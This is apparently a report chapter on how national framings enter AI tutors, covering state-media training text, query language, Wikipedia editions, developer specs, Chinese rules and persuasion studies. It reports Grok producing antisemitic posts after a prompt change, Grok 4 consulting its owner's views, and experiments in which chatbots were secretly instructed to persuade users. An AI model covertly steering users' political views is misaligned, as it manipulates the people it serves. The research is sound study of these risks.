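A national framing can get into a model by three routes. The training text may favour one country's account. The developer may train or instruct the model to answer in a certain way. The law may require the developer to do so. Researchers have studied the first route most closely, partly because it best explains the query-language effect.

### State media in the training text

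*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six linked studies on whether governments that control their media also influence AI models. Five of the studies concern China, where the team could trace the text. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as articles, and an app called Xuexi Qiangguo distributes approved news. The team collected about 530,000 scripted articles and almost 200,000 from the app, and called both "state-coordinated media".

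The researchers first looked for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, because AI companies rarely disclose what they train commercial models on. Software compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match when they overlapped so much that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. It matched 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of CulturaX's Chinese text. That is close to Wikipedia's share of The Pile, another common training set. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

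The second study tested commercial models for traces of the same text. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that are typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest almost word for word. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases common on the ordinary Chinese web. The phrases were therefore very probably in the models' training data, but that doesn't mean they affected the models' other output.

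Only the third study changed what a model learned from, so it is the one that shows the text causing a slant. The team took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from similar dates
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

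Every copy then got the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had only the fine-tuning. If the extra text had no effect, the copy's answer would be more favourable to the government about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

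All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. Unscripted articles on similar events, from media under the same state control, had a smaller effect. So the effect comes partly from the scripts themselves and not only from Chinese news in general.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that propaganda is a small fraction of the vast and varied text commercial models learn from, so an experiment on a small model trained on little else gives no evidence about them. Waight and colleagues replied that the fraction isn't small on political subjects, but agreed that nobody outside the companies can run a fully realistic test. Models also tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and these copies were trained on the Chinese articles late. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but doesn't measure how far it has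 shifted ChatGPT.

The team looked for signs of that shift by asking commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one from each language, both translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons about China. For other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would produce. When an AI judged the answers instead, larger models showed a bigger difference than smaller ones from the same company.

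A fifth study found the same pattern with questions real people had asked online about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The team also sorted a sample of political requests people had sent ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for text for things like school essays and work documents, so some pupils have probably already handed in this framing as homework.

These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but not why. Chinese-language text might be more favorable to China even without state influence, because people everywhere tend to write warmly about their own country.

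The last study tested whether the pattern holds beyond China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. Four models answered about 134 political questions per country, in the national language and in English. In countries where Reporters Without Borders rates the press as less free, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

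This is only a correlation. Countries without a free press also differ from the rest in wealth and in how much their citizens write online, and either could affect the answers. The team got similar results with five other measures of media control, and mostly also with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of English or of one index.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, led a repeat of the main tests on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 means the two move in exactly opposite directions. The newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones.

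The repeat changed one part of the original method by excluding questions that a model refused in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the team's page on the 37 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent, so the models' scores are based on somewhat different questions. A correlation of −0.89 is very high for data about countries, but it is no better than the original at separating press freedom from the other factors that vary with it.

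### Why the language of the question matters

A question in Chinese raises the probability of text that followed similar wording in training, and most of that text was in Chinese. The answer therefore leans towards accounts that are common in Chinese, even though the model stores what it learned from every language in the same parameters and could in principle draw on English texts too.

The experiment with Llama 2 supports this explanation. After the model was trained on scripted news in simplified Chinese, its answers in other languages also became more favourable to China's government. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer fragments with simplified Chinese. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the same explanation and illustrates it with the dispute over islands in the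 Aegean, where documents in Turkish more often support Turkey's position and those in Greek more often support Greece's. The explanation also fits Salnikov and colleagues' finding that language had only a weak effect when prompts supplied both countries' accounts.

An American model that answers in the local language may therefore repeat the local government's framing. A government that controls its press could get a tutor that favors its views without asking for one, and critics who read the tutor's system prompt would find nothing to object to.

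A country that shares its language with a larger neighbour seems to have less influence over the answers models give in that language, and even a country with a language almost to itself has surprisingly little. Waight and colleagues tested this with questions about vaccination schedules, for which each country has an official answer. They asked models in 56 languages how old a child should be for a particular dose, and the most common answer was the age in the American schedule, whatever the language. For doses where a country's schedule differs from the American one, they estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own answer 17 per cent of the time if 98 per cent of the language's speakers live there, and 8 per cent if only 60 per cent do.

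Nobody has published a test of how this affects Russian-speaking pupils in Estonia or Kazakhstan, so the effects can only be inferred. Russia was not among the 37 countries. Much of the Russian text online comes from Russia, whose government controls its media, although Ukrainians, exiles and Central Asians also write in Russian. An Estonian pupil who asks ordinary ChatGPT in Russian about the Soviet annexation of 1940 might get an answer closer to the Russian government's account than a classmate who asks in Estonian. In Kazakhstan, where the state supplies ChatGPT Edu to teachers, a lesson plan on the famine of the 1930s could place less blame on the Soviet government in Russian than in Kazakh. The Kazakh version might be slanted too, since Kazakhstan's government also restricts the press.

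The closest evidence concerns the present war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian), the models averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. Estonia was among the five countries whose languages produced the most pro-Ukrainian scores. Pupils asking in Estonian and in Russian would therefore both get answers that favour Ukraine, but less strongly in Russian.

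Russian is also less of an exception than the theory might suggest. The average score across countries was −48, and in Mandarin the models scored −43, slightly closer to Russia's side than in Russian. Chupilkin suggests that both sides' wartime messages entered the training text in many languages, but did not trace any of them there. Some of the variation may simply be error. The score closest to Russia's side was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with so little text available that the models may have handled the statements badly.

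Open-weight models can do worse on Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested several and found that they differed from one another most in that language. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians and Russians are distinct nations or a single people, Google's Gemma gave the "distinct" position only 35 per cent support.

### Wikipedia's language editions

Text can carry a national framing without state involvement. Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia separately, under a shared rule of neutrality. AI companies commonly train models on Wikipedia because it is free and well organised.

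Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared 16,058 articles from 20 language editions about battles in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and used software to score how much power and initiative the verbs gave each side. For example, "defeated" gives an army more power than "survived". When an edition's own language community had fought in the battle, the portrayals of the two sides often differed. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions gave their own side more power and initiative than the enemy, and the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less. A weaker portrayal can still be patriotic, since those three editions often describe their own side as resisting and defending. When the community had not been involved, the editions described the battle in much the same way.

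Much of the difference reflects who won. The larger the share of its battles a side had won, the more powerful its own edition made it look relative to the enemy (a correlation of 0.95), and even an accurate account would show a winning army defeating its enemy more often. But after Xia and Gomez-Zara controlled for the result of each battle, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions still portrayed their own side as stronger than the English edition did.

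Wikipedia's language editions also rely on different historians. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) examined the articles on the Battle of Posada of 1330, in which Wallachia, later part of Romania, fought Hungary. Of the 119 sources that the Romanian, Hungarian and English editions cite, only two appear in more than one edition. In the Romanian edition, 91 per cent of citations support the Romanian account, while those in the Hungarian edition are split almost evenly between the two sides. Editors cite books they can read, so part of the difference is innocent. But a model trained on the Romanian edition still learns mostly one country's scholarship.

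Creanga and colleagues also followed articles on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, the same year it annexed Estonia. The Romanian edition gave Soviet deportations considerable space throughout. The Russian edition hardly mentioned them for almost two decades, and its 2024 version covered them only slightly. The scores call for some caution because an AI model produced most of them and the researchers work in Bucharest, but it is easier to judge whether a text mentions deportations than whether it is fair. Training collections also keep older copies of web pages, so a model may still learn from versions that hardly mention the deportations after editors have added them.

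A few people can strongly influence what is written in a small language. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite research on the Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators had enough control to keep nationalist revisions in place for years. Control of the Serbian edition was more widely shared, and it did not have similar distortions, although the two languages are very close.

Nobody has traced a model's answer about a war back to a particular Wikipedia edition. If models do pick up the differences between editions, though, the language of the question would matter most for wars in which the pupil's own country fought, and schools usually spend the most time on those.

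### What the maker trains and instructs

A model's maker can strengthen, weaken or reverse the national framings that the model learns from its training text. Some makers publish a document that describes how their models should behave. During fine-tuning, human raters or other AI models typically score sample answers against such a document, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI calls its version "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's version is Claude's constitution, under which the model should use neutral terms rather than loaded ones on contested subjects.

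These documents mostly set defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions by who can override them and whether doing so takes an explicit request or only a hint from the context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outline of that version by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules that a user can change. A pupil can thus ask for and get a speech defending the annexation of 1940 for a debating exercise, but an ordinary question should get an objective answer.

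A general rule to be objective doesn't settle particular cases. An objective tutor could be one that calls the events of 1940 an occupation, as Estonia does, or one that describes the term as disputed because Russia rejects it. Whoever scores the sample answers has to choose. Companies rarely publish those scores, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's wording comes from its training text or from the raters.

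Attempts to correct a bias can also distort history. Waight and colleagues recall that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 after users shared historically inaccurate ones. Google said the tool sometimes overcompensated in trying to show diverse groups of people.

A maker can also change a model's political output within days, without retraining it. Over a weekend in July 2025, xAI added an instruction to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the instruction allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. By Tuesday Grok was posting antisemitic comments, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction the same day.

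xAI later gave a slightly different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. An update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The two accounts may refer to different instructions, but in both a few lines of text were enough. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact, which Poynter owns, that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He also noted that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, which are often full of conspiracy theories. The new instruction probably brought out material that the model had already learned.

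xAI also published Grok's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing software code, so outsiders could check it for instructions of this kind. But the prompt doesn't explain everything. Later that month, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Its prompt contained no such instruction, and in fact asked for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The programmer Simon Willison's explanation was that the model had information that xAI made it and that Musk owns xAI. A ministry that read only the prompt would have missed this, while one that tried a few political questions could have noticed it.

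El Salvador announced its agreement with xAI five months later. A tutor with its own system prompt wouldn't necessarily receive an instruction that xAI wrote for X, but xAI could make a similar change to the model itself. Whether the agreement requires xAI to notify the ministry of such changes is not public.

### What Chinese law requires

Chinese companies have less freedom to choose how their models answer. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures ban output that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

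A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, turned these values into a test with pass marks. It became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company prepares three banks of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks, including threats to national unity | 2,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
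| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs. To pass, a company's model therefore has to give answers about Chinese history that the authorities find acceptable, and can't refuse every question about the past. For a school tutor, these answers matter more than the refusals, because a pupil has no reason to question a fluent answer but would notice a refusal.

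The standard also covers the training text. A company must check each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. Information guidance can therefore affect a Chinese model both through the state media it learns from and through what the company filters out or trains into it.

The tests of Chinese models fit this account. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek never departed from the Chinese government's position on the four relevant issues, however the researchers varied the prompt. According to *Model Audit*, another page of the Waight team's replication, DeepSeek V4 Pro also answers questions about China very favourably in English, calling the legal system "fundamentally fair and just". If the slant came only from Chinese-language text, its English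 answers should be noticeably less favourable. The small difference between the languages suggests that the company trained the model to give such answers in any language, although a larger share of Chinese text in training could have a similar effect.

Not every Chinese model behaves this way. In Lim and Röttger's English tests, the older DeepSeek-V3 was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini, perhaps partly because the prompts asked for letters and reports rather than direct judgements of the government. DeepSeek may also have changed its training between versions, so a ministry can't assume that a result for one of its models holds for the next.

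Other countries' laws can have similar effects. Russia's law against "discrediting" the armed forces already limits what teachers can say about the war in Ukraine, and presumably also limits what Yandex lets its chatbot Alice say. The United States has no comparable test for models offered to the public, though it sets political neutrality conditions for those its government buys.

China's measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't bind a ministry in another country that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The ministry also avoids any filter that the model's developer adds to its website or app. But the developer may have already trained the model to pass the test in China, and retraining doesn't necessarily remove the effect of that training.

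## Whether a tutor's framing changes what pupils believe

A national framing in a tutor's answers would do little harm if it did not change what pupils believe. No published study appears to have tested whether it does. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which adults read AI texts or talked to chatbots, and from reforms in China and Taiwan that gave some pupils new textbooks while others of almost the same age kept the old ones.

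### One reading of an AI summary

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a history lesson. In it, 1,912 American adults read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the Third World Liberation Front's student protests of 1968, which led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

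Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and the rest read one of three versions written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it answers that a liberal or a conservative might give to political survey questions. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

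| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Here the standard deviation was about 0.7 of a point, so a difference of 0.1 gives a d of 0.14, which is small. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default AI text is more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 54 per cent, compared with 50 if the text had no effect. The average would also shift by 0.1 if one reader in ten moved a whole point and the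 other nine didn't move.

The result for the default summaries is not very secure. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect in any group. This doesn't contradict the overall result, because small effects are harder to detect in a split sample. But a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is harder to reconcile with the overall result. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 of a point, while the conservative version clearly moved only conservatives.

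The results also depend on the choice of Wikipedia as the baseline. The researchers don't regard Wikipedia as unbiased, and if they had used the default AI text instead, the conservative version would have had the larger effect, about 0.2 of a point. A ministry would want to compare a tutor with its own textbook, and that difference could be larger or smaller than any in the table.

Both events are also American, and the slant was left or right, not national. GPT-4o produced liberal framings for a range of similar American events, but this is little evidence of how an Estonian would react to a foreign account of 1940. Participants read each text once and answered straight away. Karell calls the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) but adds that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, which the experiment did not test.

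*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found the same kind of effect outside history. Its 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on four public issues, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. How far they moved depended partly on how familiar they were with the issue and how much they trusted AI in general.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as the opinion study, tested what readers remember. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either an AI summary or a blog post by experts. The second used Wikipedia, with the same two events and the same number of participants as the opinion study, so it probably involved the same people. In both experiments, readers of the AI text answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48, more than three times the default summary's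 effect on opinion). The researchers think this is because the AI texts were easier to read. The first experiment also gave the AI an advantage, because the researchers had supplied the model with the quiz questions and answers. The second avoided this by using only questions that every text could answer. Neither experiment tested memory beyond the same session.

Readers of the slanted AI summaries also remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, and labelling the text as AI-written did not reduce recall. A history teacher who gave a factual quiz after a tutor session could therefore see good marks and no sign that the text had also shifted pupils' opinions.

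### Conversations with a chatbot

A tutor's framing may be more persuasive than a printed summary's because the tutor talks with the pupil. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a model instructed to persuade was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

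Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders on British political issues. The models were more persuasive than every human group, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached.

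An AI tutor's ordinary answers are also long, factual and immediate, and a teacher talking to a whole class can't give each pupil answers like that. The models' lead over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 percentage points against 5.4), and pupils often know very little about a topic when they start it. But these models were used to change people's minds, and the participants had agreed to discuss politics, neither of which is normal in schoolwork.

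The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

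Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert effect seems to have been small mainly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, usually as a short aside, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about economic topics.

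These results offer little support for Karell's idea that small effects compound. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject encountered it over twice as often as others, but were no more persuaded. However, even they averaged fewer than two such conversations, and a pupil might have far more in a term on the Second World War.

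A smaller test in the same project was more like homework because the researchers set the topic, as a teacher would. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a more positive view of social media and the rest a balanced account of its advantages and disadvantages. Compared with the balanced account, the positive one moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The participants were adults and the chatbot was instructed to be one-sided, but the result suggests that setting the topic matters a lot.

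### Reforms of textbooks in China and Taiwan

Textbooks offer better evidence on long exposure. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines a new high school politics curriculum that China introduced between 2004 and 2010, partly to shape pupils' political views. Provinces switched in different years. Within a province, everyone who entered high school in the year of the switch used the new textbooks for three years, while pupils one year ahead kept the old ones.

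The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had attended school in 29 provinces. They measured how much attitudes differed between neighbouring year groups where the books had changed, and subtracted the difference between the same year groups where the books hadn't. This method, called difference in differences, is meant to separate the effect of the new books from other changes in China over time and from differences in wealth and politics between provinces. It can still go wrong if something else affected only the first year group with new books. The results held when the researchers controlled for school spending, changes of provincial leaders and existing local trends.

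Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates: of the people who would not otherwise have held a view, the share who came to hold it because of the books. The median rate across all questions was 8 per cent, and the rate exceeded 20 per cent on more than a quarter of them.

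The students might just have been repeating what they had learned for the exam, which the researchers tried to prevent by asking for opinions in a form that no exam used. Trust in officials rose, but trust in banks, charities and people in general did not, so the books hadn't just taught students to give trusting answers. Some views also did not change as the government wanted. The books had no significant effect on national identity, and attitudes to the environment shifted slightly against the government's aims. Peking University's students are unusual in having learned their schoolbooks very well, though they are also known for being critical of the government.

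Taiwan's reform concerned history directly, and much of what it changed was framing, in both emphasis and wording. Pupils who entered junior high school from September 1997 used a new textbook series, *Knowing Taiwan*, which devoted 116 pages to Taiwan's history, up from 16 in the old books. The old books had often used "our country" to mean China, while the new ones named Taiwan and China separately.

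Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, used the school entry rule to isolate the effect of the new books. Children born in August 1984 just missed them and those born in September got them, but both groups grew up through the same elections and crises. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which measures any jump in the outcome at the cutoff after allowing for gradual change on either side. At ages 18 to 23, 61 per cent of people who had used the old books called themselves Taiwanese only, rather than Chinese or both. The share was 18 percentage points higher among those who had used the new ones.

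That is a large effect from a small sample of 427 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 35 points. Leaving out people born from March to May 1984 reduces the estimate to 13 points. Hong and Lyu report in *Not Always a Panacea* that the effect changes direction when they select the range of birth dates by a standard statistical method. Chen and colleagues got similar results with every range they tried between 12 and 24 months on each side, so the reversal may come from a narrower range with very few people in it. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

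Chen and colleagues found the effect only among pupils on the academic track, who studied the textbooks hardest. It was 31 points for them and a statistically insignificant 4 for vocational pupils. The difference between readers of the old and new books also shrank over time. By 2010 to 2015, when these people were between 24 and 33, 79 per cent of those who had used the old books called themselves Taiwanese only, against 83 per cent of those who had used the new ones. Readers of the new books had kept their view, and readers of the old ones had come to share it, probably because Taiwanese society was moving the same way. The effect of a curriculum that went against the general trend might fade differently.

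Hong and Lyu studied a later reform, in 2006, that separated Taiwan's history from China's in academic senior high schools. They compared the year groups before and after the reform, using people who had not taken the academic track as a control. The new textbooks strengthened Taiwanese identity, as the government intended, but also strengthened Chinese identity. Pupils who had used them also sought out more information about both Taiwan and China, which suggests the reform made them more curious about the question of identity.

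The table puts the main results on one scale. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the AI text, the conversation or the new book leans further in its direction than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

| Study | Exposure | Time of measurement | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI summaries of two events | At once | 0.14 | 54 |
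| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | At once | 0.36 | 60 |
| Velez and colleagues | Set discussion with a one-sided chatbot | Three weeks later | 0.10 | 53 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | At the end | 0.034 | 51 |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Three years of a politics curriculum | One to four years after school | 0.1–0.2 | 53–56 |
| Chen and colleagues | New history textbooks | Ages 18 to 23 | About 0.37 | 59 |

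The effects of a single AI summary and of three years of Chinese politics lessons can't be compared directly, even though they appear to be about the same size, because the readers of the summary gave their opinions within minutes and the Chinese students gave theirs years later. If the summary's effect faded as quickly as that of the GPT-4o conversations, only about 0.05 standard deviations would be left after a month.

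### Reasons a tutor might matter more or less

The best reason to expect larger effects from a tutor is that pupils could use it for years, whereas Shu and colleagues' readers saw only two short texts. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a natural opening in the conversation, but a history syllabus creates one every week. A pupil who asks about the same war for an essay, a revision exercise and a test would get framing from the same base model each time.

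Trust could add to this, because a tutor that has been right about quadratic equations all year may seem equally reliable on a border dispute. The evidence for this is weak so far. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study trusted the chatbot slightly more after four weeks of use. Covert persuasion seemed to work better on those who trusted it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased. Pupils might more easily notice a foreign framing that contradicts what they hear at school, which could make them trust the tutor less.

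Teachers and exams probably limit a tutor's effect more than anything else. In Taiwan, all pupils took the same entrance exam, but the new books measurably affected only the academic-track pupils, who generally studied them harder. Exams normally follow the national curriculum, so a pupil who wants good marks will learn the textbook's account of 1940 even if the tutor's is different. The tutor may have more influence on topics that the exam leaves out, such as a war that gets two pages in the textbook. It might also have more influence where teachers use it to write lessons, as in Kazakhstan, because its framing then carries the teacher's authority.

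Parents and rival media may protect pupils less than one would hope. In the Chinese study, students who followed foreign media or whose parents belonged to the Communist Party held different opinions from the others, but the new textbooks changed their opinions about as much as everyone else's. The *Knowing Taiwan* books had their largest effect in places where fewer adults identified as Taiwanese, so an unfamiliar account can be more persuasive than one pupils already hear at home. By contrast, Hong and Lyu found that pupils reacted to the 2006 textbooks by looking for other sources. A pupil with a phone can do that in seconds, though often by asking another chatbot built on the same base model.

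The effect of a tutor's framing may depend most on how much pupils use the tutor for history, but no country publishes that figure. In Estonia, fewer than one in five eligible pupils used the app in a typical week by March 2026. If one in twenty of their questions were about history, most pupils would rarely see the tutor's account of any disputed event. The average effect would then be close to zero, as defenders of the learning-first view expect. It could still be substantial for the few pupils who ask about the past every week, or for a class whose teacher sets homework that uses the tutor.

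For now, the effect seems likely to be small for the average pupil but larger when a teacher assigns an unfamiliar topic. Even a small average effect could matter to a country, since a default tutor would push a whole year group in the same direction. But adults' opinions minutes after reading are a poor guide to what a 16-year-old will believe at 25. *High-Risk Memories* (2026), an audit of how AI applications represent Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, also describes the long-term consequences for remembrance as unclear.

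### A trial with pupils

A trial in schools could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers would need at least two versions of the tutor's history answers, each of which a reasonable historian could defend, because no ethics committee should let them give pupils deliberate propaganda. One version could be the foreign model's ordinary answers, and the other could be the same model's answers based on the national textbook. Before the trial, historians who don't know which version is which would rate how far the framings differ. If the framings hardly differ, the trial can't test the effect of framing.

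Researchers should assign whole schools at random, since pupils in the same class talk to each other. They could also give half the schools the foreign model's account of the annexation of 1940 and the textbook-based account of another disputed event, and give the other half the reverse. Every school would then have the same tutor, and each half would serve as a comparison for the other. A third group with no tutor for history would show whether either version changes what pupils believe compared with ordinary lessons.

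The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 pupils if they could assign each pupil separately. But pupils who are taught together tend to think somewhat alike, so each adds less information. With 25 pupils from each school and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises to about 3,500 pupils in 140 schools. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take over 27,000 pupils, more than all those in Estonia's grades 10 and 11. Asking the same questions before the trial and swapping the topics between schools would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

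Researchers should measure pupils' opinions with questions that don't resemble an exam, asked in each language that pupils speak at home. They would ask them before the lessons, just after, a year later and, ideally, some years after the pupils leave school. They would also need to count how often each pupil discussed the event with the tutor, and record what the teacher said about it, to distinguish a tutor that doesn't persuade pupils from one they don't use. The University of Tartu's trial in Estonia already follows pupils who use a tutor, so adding a few questions about the past would be a cheap way to start.

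## National models and retrained foreign models

A ministry that dislikes a foreign model's account of the past can add instructions and approved texts, have the supplier fine-tune the model, retrain an open-weight model, or train a new model from scratch. Each option costs more than the one before it and gives the ministry more control. Governments often call both retrained models and those trained from scratch "sovereign", although a retrained model keeps much of what it learned in its original training by a foreign developer.

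### What each option can change

Instructions and retrieval do not change the model's parameters. They suit disputes the ministry has foreseen, because a textbook passage about 1940 gives the model facts and wording to follow. They may also weaken the query-language effect, which was small in Salnikov and colleagues' test, where every prompt contained both countries' accounts. But if a pupil asks about something the approved texts leave out, the answer depends on the model's training text and on what the supplier's raters rewarded. The model also retains anything the supplier trained into it to comply with the law of the supplier's own country.

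Fine-tuning by the supplier, on examples the ministry provides, changes the model a little more deeply. It can change its answers even to questions that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't replace the original training text. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adds further training for local markets rather than retraining its models, which would cost too much. The supplier also keeps the parameters and its own rules, so the ministry has to negotiate every change.

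To retrain an open-weight model, a developer usually continues the original training with a large amount of national text, then fine-tunes the result. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe how Japanese companies do this with Alibaba's Qwen models, using web pages, Wikipedia and a free library of Japanese literature. The ministry or its contractor can shape both the added text and the fine-tuning, but the model is still built on the foreign maker's training. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that new text can have a large effect, but mainly in its own language and related ones. Retraining in Japanese might therefore leave a model's answers in Chinese largely unchanged.

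Only training a model from scratch lets a country choose all the training text and all the people who rate the model's answers. But a small language has too little text to train a capable model, so the developer has to add a lot of text in English or a larger neighbour's language, which brings in the framings common in that language. The country's own laws and state media can shape the model too.

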